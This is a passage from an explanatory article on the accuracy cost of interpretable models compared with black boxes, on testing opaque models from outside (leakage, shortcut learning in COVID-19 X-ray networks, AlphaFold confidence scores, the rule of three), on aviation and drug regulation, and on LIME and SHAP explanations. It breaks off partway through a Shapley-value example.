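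The theory has weaknesses that matter in practice. A researcher can't verify that the true Rashomon set contains a simple model, because this depends on data nobody has collected. "Simple" in the theorems refers to the mathematical size of the class, so a simple class may still contain models that a person can't read. The link between noise and large Rashomon sets rests mostly on experiments, by the 2023 paper's own account. That paper's experiment on tree depth compares only shallow trees with deep ones, so a black box made of many trees could still predict better than either.

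### Benchmarks of readable models and boosted trees

For tabular data, the usual black box is a gradient-boosted ensemble. It adds up the outputs of many small decision trees, often hundreds, each fitted to the errors left by the earlier ones. XGBoost, LightGBM and CatBoost are the standard programs. The explainable boosting machine (EBM) also uses boosting, but each of its trees uses only one input or one pair of inputs, so all the trees for a single input add up to one curve that a person can plot.

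Krishnamoorthy (2026), in *Complexity-Budgeted, Interaction-Aware Interpretable Model for Tabular Data*, compared six methods on 40 yes-or-no prediction tasks. Twenty-four used real data, on subjects such as credit risk and health, and 16 were synthetic tests of how well a method handles combinations of inputs. Across all 40 tasks, the EBM had a mean rank of 2.75, LightGBM 2.80 and XGBoost 3.20, where lower is better. Their mean AUCs were 0.919, 0.917 and 0.917.

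The more compact models did slightly worse. RuleFit, which extracts if-then rules from trees and adds them with weights, had a mean AUC of 0.912. Krishnamoorthy's two models, which also limit the number of parts, had 0.911 and 0.905. They trailed the leaders by 0.6 to 1.4 AUC points. A point is 0.01, or one more wrongly ordered pair in a hundred. The synthetic tests helped the EBM, while on the real data LightGBM led by 0.0014, a difference too small to matter in most uses.

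Some readable models do far worse than this on some data. Elhadri, Schlötterer and Seifert (2025) tested older methods on seven public datasets in *XNNTAB* and reported macro F1. For each class, F1 combines the share of the model's predictions of that class that are correct with the share of that class's cases it finds. Macro F1 averages these scores over the classes, so a rare class counts as much as a common one.

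| Dataset | Logistic regression | Decision tree | XGBoost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Credit risk | 0.701 | 0.645 | 0.716 |
| Income (Adult) | 0.782 | 0.787 | 0.815 |
| Spam | 0.921 | 0.915 | 0.957 |
| Customer churn | 0.601 | 0.735 | 0.750 |
| Gesture phases | 0.224 | 0.448 | 0.638 |
| Car ratings | 0.358 | 0.932 | 0.974 |
| Forest cover | 0.476 | 0.844 | 0.942 |

On the forest cover dataset, logistic regression is 0.466 behind XGBoost, but a decision tree closes about four fifths of that gap. Someone who tried only the linear model would greatly overestimate how much worse readable models predict on this dataset. The tree may be too big to read, though, since the table marks trees as interpretable without giving their size.

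Most of the table fits Rudin's account. Credit risk is noisy, no method predicts it well, and logistic regression does nearly as well as XGBoost. Car ratings and forest cover are much more predictable, and the linear model does badly on both. Semenova and colleagues had found fewer good trees for the car data than for noisier datasets such as COMPAS. The gesture data fits less well. Even XGBoost scores only 0.638, which might suggest noise, but the decision tree scores 0.19 lower. A low score for the best model therefore doesn't guarantee that a simple one will match it.

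*Interpretable ML Under the Microscope*, the largest comparison of readable models, ranks 16 interpretable methods on 216 datasets. On tasks that involved predicting a quantity, the EBM came first, though symbolic regression was statistically indistinguishable from it in direct comparisons of accuracy. On yes-or-no tasks, the EBM kept a slight lead and the other methods had no stable order. These results help in choosing which readable model to try first, but they don't show how the accuracy of readable models compares with that of black boxes, because the study didn't include any black boxes.

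### Tabular foundation models

Since 2025, tabular foundation models have replaced boosted trees as the most accurate general method for standard tabular problems. The best known is TabPFN, from the company Prior Labs. Its makers train a large neural network once, on a huge number of artificial tables. A user then gives the network a table of labelled and unlabelled cases, and it predicts the missing labels without further training. The current version, described in Prior Labs' *TabPFN-3.5* (2026), has 220 million parameters.

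TabArena, a public benchmark with 51 datasets, covers both these models and EBMs. It ranks methods by Elo, the rating system from chess, and gives a random forest with default settings a rating of 1000. A lead of 400 points corresponds to about ten wins for every loss. It also reports "improvability", the average percentage by which a method's error would fall if the user switched to the best method for each dataset. Cheng, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *TabAbax*, print the full leaderboard of 99 entries as of late October, including these:

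| Method | Elo | Improvability |
|---|---|---|
| TabPFN-3.5 | 1859 | 7.6% |
| CatBoost, tuned | 1389 | 16.9% |
| XGBoost, tuned | 1336 | 18.1% |
| EBM, tuned | 1220 | 21.2% |
| Random forest, default | 1000 | 28.0% |
| Linear model, tuned | 949 | 34.6% |

Foundation models hold the top ten places. The ratings imply that tuned XGBoost beats a tuned EBM about two times in three, and that TabPFN-3.5 beats the EBM about 39 times in 40.

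Elo measures how often a method wins, but not by how much. Improvability gives a rough idea of the margin, since a method with improvability *I* has about 1/(1 − *I*) times the error of the best one. If error is 1 − AUC and TabPFN-3.5 has an AUC of 0.90 on some dataset, the averages in the table imply an AUC of about 0.887 for XGBoost and 0.883 for the EBM. The EBM is then a little under two percentage points behind TabPFN-3.5 and about half a point behind XGBoost, which is roughly compatible with Krishnamoorthy's near-tie.

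The EBM's position has worsened mainly because the best methods have improved. In the original benchmark paper, *TabArena* (2025), a tuned EBM had an improvability of 15.0% and tuned XGBoost 9.4%. Both figures have risen since, and XGBoost's has almost doubled.

These results count against one of Rudin's stronger statements. She wrote in 2025 that very complex neural networks "haven't made a dent" on many noisy problems, because they can't. Lending is one of her examples of a noisy field. Yet *Tabular Foundation Models for Credit Risk Prediction* (2026) found that TabPFN-3, the previous version, had a higher mean AUC than CatBoost on 13 of 14 datasets about loan defaults. *A Mechanistic Study of Tabular Foundation Models* (2026) reports an average score of 0.854 for TabPFN and 0.828 for XGBoost over 49 classification datasets. Noise evidently leaves some room for a better method. As the Rashomon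 argument suggests, readable models with the same accuracy may exist that nobody has found, but a hospital can't use them until someone does.

The advantage isn't universal. In *Tabular Foundation Models Are Effectively Shallow* (2026), TabPFN-3 scored slightly higher than XGBoost on two small medical datasets, one on diabetes and one on heart disease, but about three AUC points lower on two intensive-care datasets, MIMIC and eICU. Foundation models also do less well when the test cases come from a later period or from a group absent in training, such as a new hospital. On the BeyondArena benchmark, Prior Labs found that tuned conventional neural networks still had the highest scores on such data and on large tables. When it left out tables with more than 100,000 rows, TabPFN-3.5 matched them.

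Some researchers are trying to combine the two approaches. *Interpretable Tabular Foundation Models via In-Context Kernel Regression* (2026) describes GAMformer, a pretrained network that produces the curves of a GAM in a single pass. The user can read the resulting model, although the network that produced it is opaque. GAMformer isn't among the 99 entries on the TabArena leaderboard, so it's hard to judge how much accuracy it loses.

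### Whether an EBM is still readable

The EBM's good results depend partly on its terms for pairs of inputs. An earlier study ranked a rival additive model, IGANN, above an EBM without these terms. *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* found the EBM ahead in many cases and attributes the difference between the two studies' results to the missing pair terms.

A pair term is a grid of values that software usually draws as a heat map. With 20 inputs there are 20 curves and 190 possible pairs. If the program keeps ten pairs, there are 30 plots, which a team can still study in an afternoon. The harder problem is that the effect of a paired input depends on the other inputs in its pairs. A doctor who wants to know how age affects the prediction has to combine the age curve with every heat map that includes age. Caruana's repair to the pneumonia model, which forced the age curve to move in one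 direction, would no longer guarantee that predicted risk moved in one direction with age.

Krishnamoorthy tried to measure this burden by counting the separate fitted values that an auditor would have to inspect. The average EBM had 3,273, almost as many as LightGBM's 3,415, while the compact models had between 120 and 131. The count somewhat overstates the burden of inspecting an EBM, because a person can see a curve made of a hundred values as one shape, unlike a hundred leaves scattered over different trees. Krishnamoorthy accepts that the units aren't equivalent and suggests timing people as they work with the models.

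A large EBM is decomposable but not simulatable in Lipton's terms, since each part makes sense but the whole is too long to work through by hand. It also fails Rudin's informal test of fitting on an index card or a sheet of paper. Readability declines gradually, and a team can limit the loss by setting the number of pairs.

Elhadri and colleagues use the word "interpretable" even more loosely. They call their network fully interpretable because its output is a weighted sum of learned features, which they describe with short rules. But on the forest data, an average of 115 features are active in each decision, and the method can't always find a rule for a feature. The network scored 0.878 there, compared with 0.844 for the decision tree, so part of its accuracy came with a loss of readability.

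### Where the cost is large

Rudin grants that complex neural networks dominate computer vision and language. She classes these problems as non-noisy. A photograph of a chair always contains a chair, so a good enough model could in principle be right every time. Because the labels contain little randomness, improvements to the model show up as better accuracy. Predicting protein structure is similar, since a protein's amino acid sequence largely determines how it folds.

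Low noise alone doesn't make readable models inaccurate. Planetary orbits are among the least noisy data in science, and Kepler's third law fits them in one line. The decision tree's score of 0.932 on car ratings is a more ordinary example. Readable models become much less accurate than complex ones when the outcome is predictable but only by a complicated function. The assumption about simple neighbours fails in such cases. No short formula in the brightness of individual pixels can detect chairs nearly as well as a good detector, so the Rashomon set may contain no simple models.

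Images are also hard to model transparently because the brightness of a single pixel, unlike a patient's age or blood pressure, has no meaning by itself. A linear model with one weight per pixel would be mathematically simple but still unreadable. Researchers can sometimes get around this by first measuring meaningful quantities, such as the diameter of a tumour, and fitting a readable model to those. They then lose any information the measurements leave out, and if a neural network makes the measurements, that step remains opaque.

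### Measuring the cost on one's own data

Published averages are a poor guide to a particular dataset. In Krishnamoorthy's study, the differences between methods were small compared with the differences between datasets. A team that has to choose a model can estimate the cost directly:

1. Decide what counts as readable before looking at any scores. The people who will read the model should set the limit, for example a tree with at most 15 leaves or an EBM with at most five pairs.
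2. Make the test resemble the intended use. If the model will run next year or in another hospital, hold out the latest year or a whole hospital.
3. Run several standard methods, including boosted trees and a foundation model. Semenova and colleagues recommend this as a cheap first check, because finding an optimal readable model can take much more computation. If very different methods score about the same on held-out data, the Rashomon set is probably large and the search is worthwhile.
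4. Fit readable models of increasing size. On all 52 datasets that the same researchers examined, the training error fell at first and then flattened as the class became more complex. The bend was often a good place to stop.
5. Compare the best readable model with the best black box by nested cross-validation. Krishnamoorthy split each dataset into five parts and held out one at a time for scoring. Within the other four, a separate three-way split chose the settings. Without this inner split, the method with more settings to try has more chances to fit the test data by luck.
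6. Look at the difference in each round as well as the average. Suppose the black box leads by 0.4, 0.9, 0.6 and 0.8 AUC points in four rounds and trails by 0.2 in the fifth. The average cost is 0.5 points, but it varies enough that the team shouldn't rely on the exact figure.

The team still has to work out the practical consequences of the difference, since a gap in AUC doesn't measure how many decisions would change. If a clinic can call back 50 of every 1,000 patients, for example, the team should count how many true cases each model places in its top 50. If the black box finds 31 and the readable model 30, using the readable model means missing one more case per 1,000 patients. The team can weigh that against the faults it expects to find by reading the model, some of which, like the asthma rule, wouldn't show up in any held-out test from the same hospital. If experts who read the model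 find errors in the data, as the engineers in New York did, the team should correct them and run both models again, because the black box may improve too.

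## Checking a black box by testing it from outside

A team may decide that its best black box is accurate enough to use even though nobody can read it. The team can't check signs and coefficients, as seismologists could with the aftershock formula, but it can run the model and compare the outputs with the right answers. How much this proves depends mainly on whether the model will be used under the conditions it was tested in.

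### Tests that need only inputs and outputs

A held-out test estimates how well a model will do on more cases from the same source. The test cases have to be independent of the training cases, which can be hard to arrange. *DOME* (Walsh, Fishman and colleagues, 2020), a set of recommendations for machine learning in biology, warns about related proteins. Proteins with a common ancestor often have very similar sequences, so a model that has memorised one may do well on another without having learned anything general. Biologists therefore remove close relatives before they split the data.

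A test at another site is more demanding because it includes some distribution shift, a difference between the data a model was built on and the data it is used on. A new hospital may have different X-ray machines and sicker patients. *Deep Neural Network Augments Performance of Junior Residents in Diagnosing COVID-19 Pneumonia* reports an AUC of 0.952 for a chest X-ray model on held-out images from its own dataset, and 0.859 on an external set. The five methods it was compared with also did worse on the external images. An AUC from the hospital that supplied a model's training data is therefore not comparable with one from elsewhere. *Artificial intelligence, explainable deep learning, and generative models for osteoporosis* gives the same caution for models of bone disease.

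Calibration is the match between predicted probabilities and observed frequencies. If a model gives each of 200 patients a 10% risk of falling ill, about 20 of them should fall ill. The standard deviation from chance alone is √(200 × 0.1 × 0.9), or about 4, so 25 cases would be unremarkable, but 45 would mean the predicted risks were too low.

The aftershock scores were too high because the base rate in training differed from the real one, and a model that moves between clinics can have the same problem. If a model flags 90% of ill patients and 10% of healthy ones, 90% of its flags are correct in a clinic where half the patients are ill. In a clinic where only 5% are ill, it flags 45 ill and 95 healthy people among 1,000 patients, so 32% of its flags are correct.

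Known physical laws let engineers check a network even where nobody has measured the right answer. They can feed it a series of increasing forces on a beam and see whether the predicted deflection ever falls. If a network predicts the flow of water through a pipe junction, the predicted outflow must equal the inflow. A violation proves that something is wrong, but passing is much weaker evidence, since a network that always predicted zero flow would also conserve water.

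Experiments are the most direct test. Researchers predict something nobody has measured, then measure it. Walsh and colleagues call such laboratory checks highly desirable but say only a fraction of publications include them. A second team can also catch faults in the first team's testing if it replicates the work with new data or new code, since rerunning the old code on the old data would only reproduce any bugs.

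### Trusting a process because of its record

In *Grounds for trust*, Durán and Formanek argue that tests like these can justify belief in a result even when the process behind it is opaque in Humphreys' sense. Their view, which they call computational reliabilism, adapts the philosopher Alvin Goldman's theory that a belief is justified if it comes from a process that tends to produce true beliefs. Goldman's example is an espresso machine. If a reliable machine made today's good cup, tomorrow's will probably be good too, whereas an unreliable machine makes a good cup only by luck.

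Under this principle, a researcher is justified in believing a computer's result if the computation gives trustworthy results most of the time. The researcher doesn't have to follow the steps or, in Goldman's version, even know that the process is reliable. Durán and Formanek find this too lax for science, because it gives scientists no reason to test their methods. They add that anyone who relies on a method of checking must be able to give reasons for trusting it, but admit they can't say where this chain of reasons ends.

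They wrote about simulations, and name four sources of reliability:

- *Verification and validation.* In the engineers' narrow sense, verification checks that a program solves its equations correctly, and validation compares the results with measurements. Durán and Formanek consider this stronger evidence than expert opinion.
- *Robustness.* Different models should give the same result. Two simulations of an influenza-like epidemic in Italy, one of individual people and one of whole districts linked by travel, agreed closely on when infections would peak. The second infected 5 to 10% more of the population, which the researchers traced to its assumption that people mix evenly.
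- *A history of successes and failures* with the same techniques.
- *Expert knowledge.* This is usually weak on its own because experts can be idiosyncratic, but it matters more in climate science, where data for validation are scarce.

The theory implies only that a process that was reliable in one situation will probably be reliable in a similar one. Critics can reply that nobody knows what counts as similar for an opaque model. Someone who understands espresso machines knows that hard water will affect the coffee but the colour of the kitchen won't. With a neural network, a difference that no expert would think important may ruin the predictions.

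Doboszewski and Elder describe a model, trained on galaxies from simulated universes, that could infer the density of matter in a universe from a single galaxy to within about 10%. But a model trained on galaxies from one family of simulations, IllustrisTNG, failed on galaxies from another, SIMBA, and vice versa. Both families are serious attempts to simulate the same physics. Because the network is opaque, nobody could easily tell which difference between the simulations caused the failures.

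Durán and Formanek accept that moving a successful method to a different field can make it unreliable. A defender of their view can say that scientists should test the model again under the new conditions, but this only works if they can find out the right answers in time. Doctors at a new hospital will soon learn the right diagnoses, but scientists can't yet check predictions about the climate of 2080 or an accident that has never happened. The objection therefore limits what a test record can justify to conditions that somebody has sampled, or has independent reasons to think are similar to the sampled ones, but it doesn't refute computational reliabilism.

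### Leakage across the sciences

The test record itself may be wrong. One common cause is leakage, the flaw that Rajiv Shah suspected in the aftershock network's data.

A standard example of misleading cross-validation comes from the textbook *The Elements of Statistical Learning* by Hastie, Tibshirani and Friedman. An analyst has 50 patients, half ill and half healthy, and 5,000 random measurements unrelated to the illness. The analyst picks the 100 measurements that correlate best with illness across all 50 patients, then cross-validates a simple classifier on them. The estimated error rate averages about 3%, but the true rate is 50% because the measurements contain no information about the illness. The analyst had already used the held-out patients' data to choose the measurements, so the test was not independent.

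Kapoor and Narayanan (2023), in *Leakage and the reproducibility crisis in machine-learning-based science*, collected reviews that had found leakage in 17 fields, affecting 294 papers. Their running list, Princeton University's *Leakage and the Reproducibility Crisis in ML-based Science*, had grown to 30 fields and 648 papers by its latest update, in May 2024. They sort the errors into three groups:

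1. The researchers didn't keep training and test data apart. Some had no test set at all, and others chose inputs or filled gaps using both sets together, as in the noise example.
2. The model used an input it shouldn't have had, such as a close proxy for the outcome. A prescription for blood-pressure tablets, for instance, would make it too easy to "predict" high blood pressure.
3. The test cases came from a different population than the one the scientific claim is about. A model of future events, for example, may have trained on data from after the events in its test.

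The total is hard to turn into a rate. Most of the reviews come from fields that had started to look for the problem, and a single review in law, which found faults in 156 of 171 papers, supplies almost a quarter of the 648. In *Scientists should use AI as a tool, not an oracle*, a post in their newsletter AI Snake Oil, Kapoor and Narayanan suggest that the count is a vast underestimate, because systematic searches in many fields find leakage in most of the papers they sample. Leakage means that a paper's evidence is weaker than claimed, but they stress that it doesn't make the conclusion false.

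Kapoor and Narayanan used the prediction of civil wars as a test case. Several papers in leading political science journals had reported that complex models such as random forests clearly beat logistic regression. In one, the researchers filled in missing values for the training and test data together. Two others reused a dataset with the same kind of fault, and a fourth used proxies for the outcome as predictors. After Kapoor and Narayanan corrected the errors, the complex models did not do substantively better than logistic regression. Leakage can therefore exaggerate how much accuracy researchers lose by choosing a readable model.

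According to Princeton University's account, no reader could have found these errors in the published papers. Kapoor and Narayanan had to go through the code and data. They propose that authors complete a "model info sheet", which asks them to explain why each type of leakage is absent, and they note that others can verify the answers only if the authors make the analysis available to rerun. Reviewers can make these checks on a black-box model because they inspect the experiment and don't need to look inside the model.

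### X-ray models that recognised the source of the image

Early in the COVID-19 pandemic, many groups reported networks that could detect the disease in chest X-rays with high accuracy. In *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal* (2020; published in *Nature Machine Intelligence* in 2021), DeGrave, Janizek and Lee examined how these groups had obtained their data. The COVID-19 images typically came from one collection, and the images of healthy lungs and other diseases from another. A network could therefore get the right answer from any consistent difference between the two collections, medical or not.

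The researchers built a dataset in the same way, combining 112,120 images without COVID-19 from the clinical centre of the US National Institutes of Health and 408 images with COVID-19 that others had gathered from scientific papers and websites. Networks trained on this dataset did very well on held-out images from the same collections, but lost half their predictive performance on images from hospitals around Valencia, Spain.

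DeGrave and colleagues then considered other explanations for the gap. Some patients with a positive laboratory test have normal-looking lungs, which might have made the Spanish images harder to classify, so the team repeated the comparison using only images in which a radiologist had seen signs of the disease. The gap remained, and simpler models had it too. Performance also fell sharply when the team trained on the Spanish data and tested on the first dataset, although the Spanish images with and without COVID-19 came from the same region.

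To find out what the networks were using, the team edited the images. X-rays carry a small letter that marks the patient's left or right side, and its style differed between the collections. The researchers swapped these markers between an image of a healthy patient and one of a patient with COVID-19. The model's odds of COVID-19 rose about a millionfold for the healthy patient (13.85 on the logarithmic scale) and fell by a factor of about 280 for the patient with COVID-19. As a control, they swapped 1,000 random patches of the same size. Only four raised the healthy patient's odds more than the marker did, and none lowered the other patient's odds as much. Moving a patient's shoulders to the top of the frame, where they tended to be in the COVID-19 images, raised the odds about 700-fold.

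The editing experiments needed no access to the network's weights. However, the team got the idea of looking at markers and shoulders from saliency maps, a type of post-hoc explanation, so it didn't work from outputs alone. Someone could have got the same idea by comparing typical images from the two collections, since the differences are visible in each collection's average image.

Testing at another hospital revealed most of this failure, but such tests can miss some shortcuts. DeGrave and colleagues found that networks could also recognise a patient's sex and the direction of the X-ray beam, and that both abilities carried over well to new hospitals. If more men than women had COVID-19 in both places, a model could use sex as a shortcut and still pass the external test. The team concluded that only a minority of their models' performance came from real signs of the disease.

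*Discovery of a Generalization Gap of Convolutional Neural Networks on COVID-19 X-Rays* reached a similar conclusion about models of this kind. As a remedy, DeGrave and Janizek recommend in Physics World's *Machine-learning models that detect COVID-19 on chest X-rays are not suitable* that every hospital in a study supply images both with and without the disease, so that markers identifying the hospital no longer reveal the diagnosis. They found that changing the data had a large effect on performance, while changing the network's design had little.

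### Protein structures

Protein structure prediction had better tests. Biologists had tried for decades to predict a protein's folded shape from its sequence of amino acids, and since 1994 they have compared methods in a contest called CASP, held every two years. The organisers collect sequences of proteins whose structures laboratories have just determined or will soon determine. Teams submit their predictions before the structures are made public, so they can't train on the answers. Independent assessors then compare the predictions with the experimental structures.

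DeepMind's network AlphaFold 2 was far more accurate than any rival at the 2020 contest. Its median error in the position of the protein's backbone was 0.96 ångströms, compared with 2.8 for the next best method (Jumper, Evans and colleagues, 2021, *Highly accurate protein structure prediction with AlphaFold*). An ångström is a ten-millionth of a millimetre, and a carbon atom is about 1.4 ångströms wide.

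AlphaFold also gives each amino acid a confidence score from 0 to 100, which predicts how well the distances from that amino acid to its neighbours will match an experimental structure. To calculate the actual score, assessors take every neighbour within 15 ångströms, find the share of predicted distances that are right to within 0.5, 1, 2 and 4 ångströms, and average the four shares. Jumper and colleagues compared predicted and actual scores on 10,795 protein chains. The fitted line was close to one-to-one, so the predicted scores were about right on average, though individual chains were scattered around the line. A biologist can therefore disregard the doubtful parts of a structure and use the rest without knowing how the network produced either.

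Later experiments found errors in the confident parts too. In *AlphaFold predictions are valuable hypotheses* (2023), Terwilliger, Liebschner and colleagues compared predictions with electron density maps from X-ray crystallography, which they had prepared without relying on an existing model of each protein. Many confident predictions fitted the maps very well, but about 10% of the amino acids with scores above 90 were off by more than 2 ångströms, enough to mislead someone designing a drug to fit a particular pocket. Some predictions had the right local shape but were distorted over longer distances. The team recommends treating even a confident prediction as a hypothesis and confirming it by experiment where the details matter.

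These findings are consistent with the CASP result, because a median error below 1 ångström allows for a substantial minority of large errors. Those errors may be in the places users care about most. AlphaFold is still a good example of what outside tests can do, because any laboratory with the right equipment can determine a structure and compare it with the prediction. But most of the more than 200 million predicted structures in its public database have no experimental counterpart, and for those users depend on the confidence score.

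### When astronomers can set opacity aside

Doboszewski and Elder turn this kind of reasoning into conditions for black hole imaging, where nobody can visit the object to check. They ask for training data that cover a wide range of physically reasonable possibilities, and for a continuing record of the biases that each choice in the algorithm may introduce. They also want astronomers to test the method first in a domain already explored by other means. If astronomers go beyond that domain, the method's results must agree with those of independent methods.

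The first three conditions are enough for routine monitoring. The Event Horizon Telescope will observe the same two black holes repeatedly, at a resolution where conventional algorithms have already produced images. A fast neural network could process the backlog, and astronomers could run the slower conventional algorithms again whenever it produced a surprising result. Doboszewski and Elder see little reason to demand an interpretable network for this work.

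A search for asteroids in old Hubble Space Telescope images shows how scientists can check a black box's results from outside. First, 11,482 volunteers found 1,488 asteroid trails. Researchers trained an opaque Google classifier on the volunteers' results and ran it on the full archive, where it flagged 2,487 possible new trails. Scientists confirmed 1,701 of them, or 68%. Nobody needs to know how the classifier works to accept those 1,701, but the confirmations don't show how many trails it missed. To estimate that, people would have to search a random sample of the images in which it found nothing.

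The conditions fail for an algorithm called PRIMO. Its makers trained it on 30,720 snapshots from simulations of hot plasma around black holes, then used it to produce an image of the black hole in the galaxy M87 that is about twice as sharp as the original from 2019. The extra sharpness comes from the simulations, in which fine details are correlated with the coarser features that the telescope can see. Doboszewski and Elder argue that astronomers shouldn't rely on these details, because no other method can yet check them. Agreement with the 2019 image isn't fully independent evidence, because both images use the same observations and PRIMO's simulations assume a black hole mass that rests partly on the 2019 analysis.

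In tests, PRIMO reconstructed simulated black holes whose spin differed from the one in its training data. A version trained on random blobs instead of simulated black holes also worked, though less efficiently. The risk that the training data contain nothing like the real object is greater for Sagittarius A*, because no single simulation satisfies all eleven constraints that astronomers have drawn from observations.

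PRIMO isn't a deep network, and Doboszewski and Elder consider its algorithm less opaque than one. Yet they trust the finest details in its output less than they would trust a deep network doing routine monitoring. In these cases an independent check is more useful than being able to see how the algorithm works. They also note that errors in astronomy rarely harm anyone, which makes it easier to wait for a second method to confirm a result.

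### How many clean tests are enough

Engineers often have to show that failures are rare before a system goes into use. Suppose a model has passed *n* independent tests without failing, and let *p* be its true chance of failure on each case. The probability of passing all *n* is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. To find the largest *p* that is still reasonably compatible with a clean record, set this probability to 5%:

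(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking natural logarithms gives *n* ln(1 − *p*) = −3.00. When *p* is small, ln(1 − *p*) is very close to −*p*, so

*p* ≈ 3/*n*

By the rule of three, if a system passes all *n* tests, an engineer can say with 95% confidence that its failure rate is at most 3/*n*. With 3,000 tests, that bound is 0.1%. If the rate were any higher, all 3,000 tests would pass less than one time in twenty. A single failure raises the bound to about 4.7/*n*.

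| Highest acceptable failure rate | Tests needed with no failures | Tests needed with one failure |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 3,000 | 4,700 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 300,000 | 470,000 |
| 1 in a million | 3 million | 4.7 million |
| 1 in a billion | 3 billion | 4.7 billion |

Good models can fail this test too. A model with a true failure rate of 1 in 10,000, a tenth of the target of 1 in 1,000, has a 26% chance of failing at least once in 3,000 cases.

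The calculation assumes that the tests are independent and resemble the cases the model will meet. Three thousand X-rays from 300 patients may count for little more than 300 tests if the model tends to get all of a patient's images right or all of them wrong. The bound is then closer to 1%. The COVID-19 networks could have passed thousands of held-out tests from their own two collections, and the resulting bound would not have applied to Valencia. Engineers must also be able to recognise a failure. If they repair the model after a failure and run the same tests again, a clean result no longer supports the bound, because they have fitted the model to the tests.

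Testing a medical device this way requires many patients but is sometimes feasible. To show that its software misses at most 1 in 1,000 tumours, a company needs to test it on 3,000 patients with tumours and find no misses. If 1% of people screened have a tumour, the company would have to screen about 300,000 people. In practice such software does miss some tumours, so the company would estimate the miss rate and compare it with the rate for radiologists reading the same images.

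Structural engineers can't use outside testing to show that a network's designs meet their reliability targets. The European standard EN 1990 recommends a reliability for ordinary buildings that corresponds to roughly one failure in a million per year. Testing this directly would mean putting up 3 million buildings and waiting to see whether any failed, which is impractical. An engineer could compare the network's designs with 3 million conventional computer calculations, but this would only limit how often the two are likely to disagree, and both might be wrong about the soil. It takes much less work to have the network propose a design and then check that one design by established methods.

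Aviation would need even more testing. Under European guidance for large aeroplanes, a catastrophic failure should be no more likely than about one in a billion per flight hour. Flying three billion test hours would take a century with a fleet of 10,000 aircraft that each fly 3,000 hours a year. Simulated flights are faster, but they include only the dangers that somebody thought to simulate.

Adding a second system can reduce the amount of testing needed. Suppose a network gives a dangerous output once in 1,000 cases, and a separate monitor misses one dangerous output in 1,000. If the two fail independently, a dangerous output gets through once in a million cases, and engineers can support each figure with a few thousand tests. To test the monitor, they would have to plant most of the dangerous outputs, since the network would produce only about 3,000 in 3 million ordinary cases. But the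 two may not fail independently. A monitor trained on the same data as the network may well miss the same cases that the network gets wrong, and planted errors might not reveal this.

### What regulators ask for

The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA, 2026) says in a conference paper that an AI tool used by an approved aviation organisation may need no qualification of its own if somebody fully and independently verifies its outputs. If people rely on the output in a safety-related activity without such a check, the tool should be qualified to a level that matches the risk. Under this rule, a network that suggests the shape of a bracket might need no qualification if engineers analyse every bracket by conventional methods, but it would need qualification if its own strength estimates replaced that analysis.

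For airborne systems, EASA wants evidence of how developers built the model as well as how it performs. It calls this AI assurance, and the part that covers training is learning assurance. Engineers can write down what conventional software must do and trace each requirement to the code. EASA says this is difficult with a trained model, because its behaviour depends on the data. Developers must therefore declare the conditions in which the system will operate, show that their data represent those conditions, and test the model on unusual and abnormal cases. After approval, operators must watch for changes in the data and falling performance.

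EASA's paper sets no required number of tests, and it states that using AI must not lower safety expectations. The rule of three suggests why the agency asks for other kinds of evidence. Test results alone could never support a rate of one in a billion, but nobody has yet worked out how much a careful training process adds to them. EASA has not yet finished its formal rules, but it proposed detailed specifications in November 2025 and published a new draft of its guidance in June 2026. *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* (Ryan, 2026) reports that the agency is now moving towards separate requirements for each area of aviation.

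The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) takes a similar approach to models that support decisions about drugs. Its January 2025 draft guidance, *Considerations for the Use of Artificial Intelligence to Support Regulatory Decision-Making*, doesn't cover medical devices. It was still a non-binding draft in October 2026, according to IntuitionLabs' *FDA AI Credibility Framework* (2026). The FDA would judge a model's credibility only for a specific "context of use". A company would define the question and the model's role in answering it, assess the risk, plan and run tests suited to that risk, document the results, and decide whether the model is adequate for that role.

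Risk in this scheme depends on how much the decision relies on the model and on how bad a wrong decision would be. In one of the FDA's examples, a model alone determines which volunteers in a drug trial can go home without overnight monitoring for a life-threatening reaction, so the risk is high. In another, a model checks how full the vials are on a production line, but the manufacturer also measures a sample of vials before release, which lowers the risk. If a model is inadequate, one option is to add other evidence so that the decision relies less on the model.

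Both agencies expect checks to continue while a model is in use. If operators learn the true outcome of each case, every case without an error increases *n* and lowers the 3/*n* bound. A retrained model may fail on different cases from the old one, so the count has to start again after each update unless the developers can show that the change doesn't matter.

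## Explanations produced for a model after training

Outside tests can establish how often a black box is right, but they don't usually show which inputs it relied on. Post-hoc explanations, such as the saliency maps that drew DeGrave and colleagues' attention to the markers on their X-rays, are meant to identify those inputs. Most methods take a trained model and a single case, and give each input a score, called an attribution, for its contribution to the output. Researchers use attributions to look for faults in a model. Some also hope to use them to learn about a disease or a protein from a model that predicts it well, which is harder to justify.

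### LIME, SHAP and saliency maps

LIME, short for "local interpretable model-agnostic explanations", fits a simple formula to the black box in the neighbourhood of one case. To explain a model's prediction for a 60-year-old patient, a program would:

1. Make many altered copies of the patient's record, with somewhat different ages, blood pressures and so on.
2. Run the black box on each copy and record the output. The patients' true outcomes play no part.
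3. Give each copy a weight that is larger the closer the copy is to the real patient.
4. Fit a linear formula to the outputs by minimising the weighted squared error, plus a penalty for using many terms.

The formula's coefficients are the explanation, and they depend on how wide a neighbourhood the analyst chooses. Suppose the black box raises the predicted risk by 20 percentage points at age 65 and otherwise ignores age. If the copies are all between 58 and 62, age gets a coefficient of zero. If they are spread evenly from 50 to 70 and weighted equally, the best-fitting line rises by about 1.1 percentage points per year of age, although the predicted risk doesn't rise at that rate at any age.

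SHAP uses an idea from game theory. In 1953 Lloyd Shapley worked out how to divide a team's winnings among its members, and SHAP treats the inputs as the team and the prediction as the winnings. Let *N* be the set of all *d* inputs, and let *v*(*S*) be the model's output when only the inputs in a subset *S* are "present". The Shapley value of input *i* is

φᵢ = Σ [ |*S*|! (*d* − |*S*| − 1)! / *d*! ] × [ *v*(*S* ∪ {*i*}) − *v*(*S*) ]

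where the sum runs over every subset *S* that leaves out *i*, and |*S*| is the number of inputs in *S*. The second bracket is the change in output when input *i* joins the others. The first is the probability that exactly the inputs in *S* come before *i* if all the inputs arrive in random order. The Shapley value is therefore the average change that *i* makes on arrival.

With two inputs, there are only two orders, and each has a probability of one half. Suppose an absent input takes its value from a healthy young reference person, and the model gives these risks:

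| Inputs taken from the patient | Predicted risk |
|---|---|
| Neither | 10% |
| Age only | 20% |
| Blood pressure only | 14% |
| Both | 40% |

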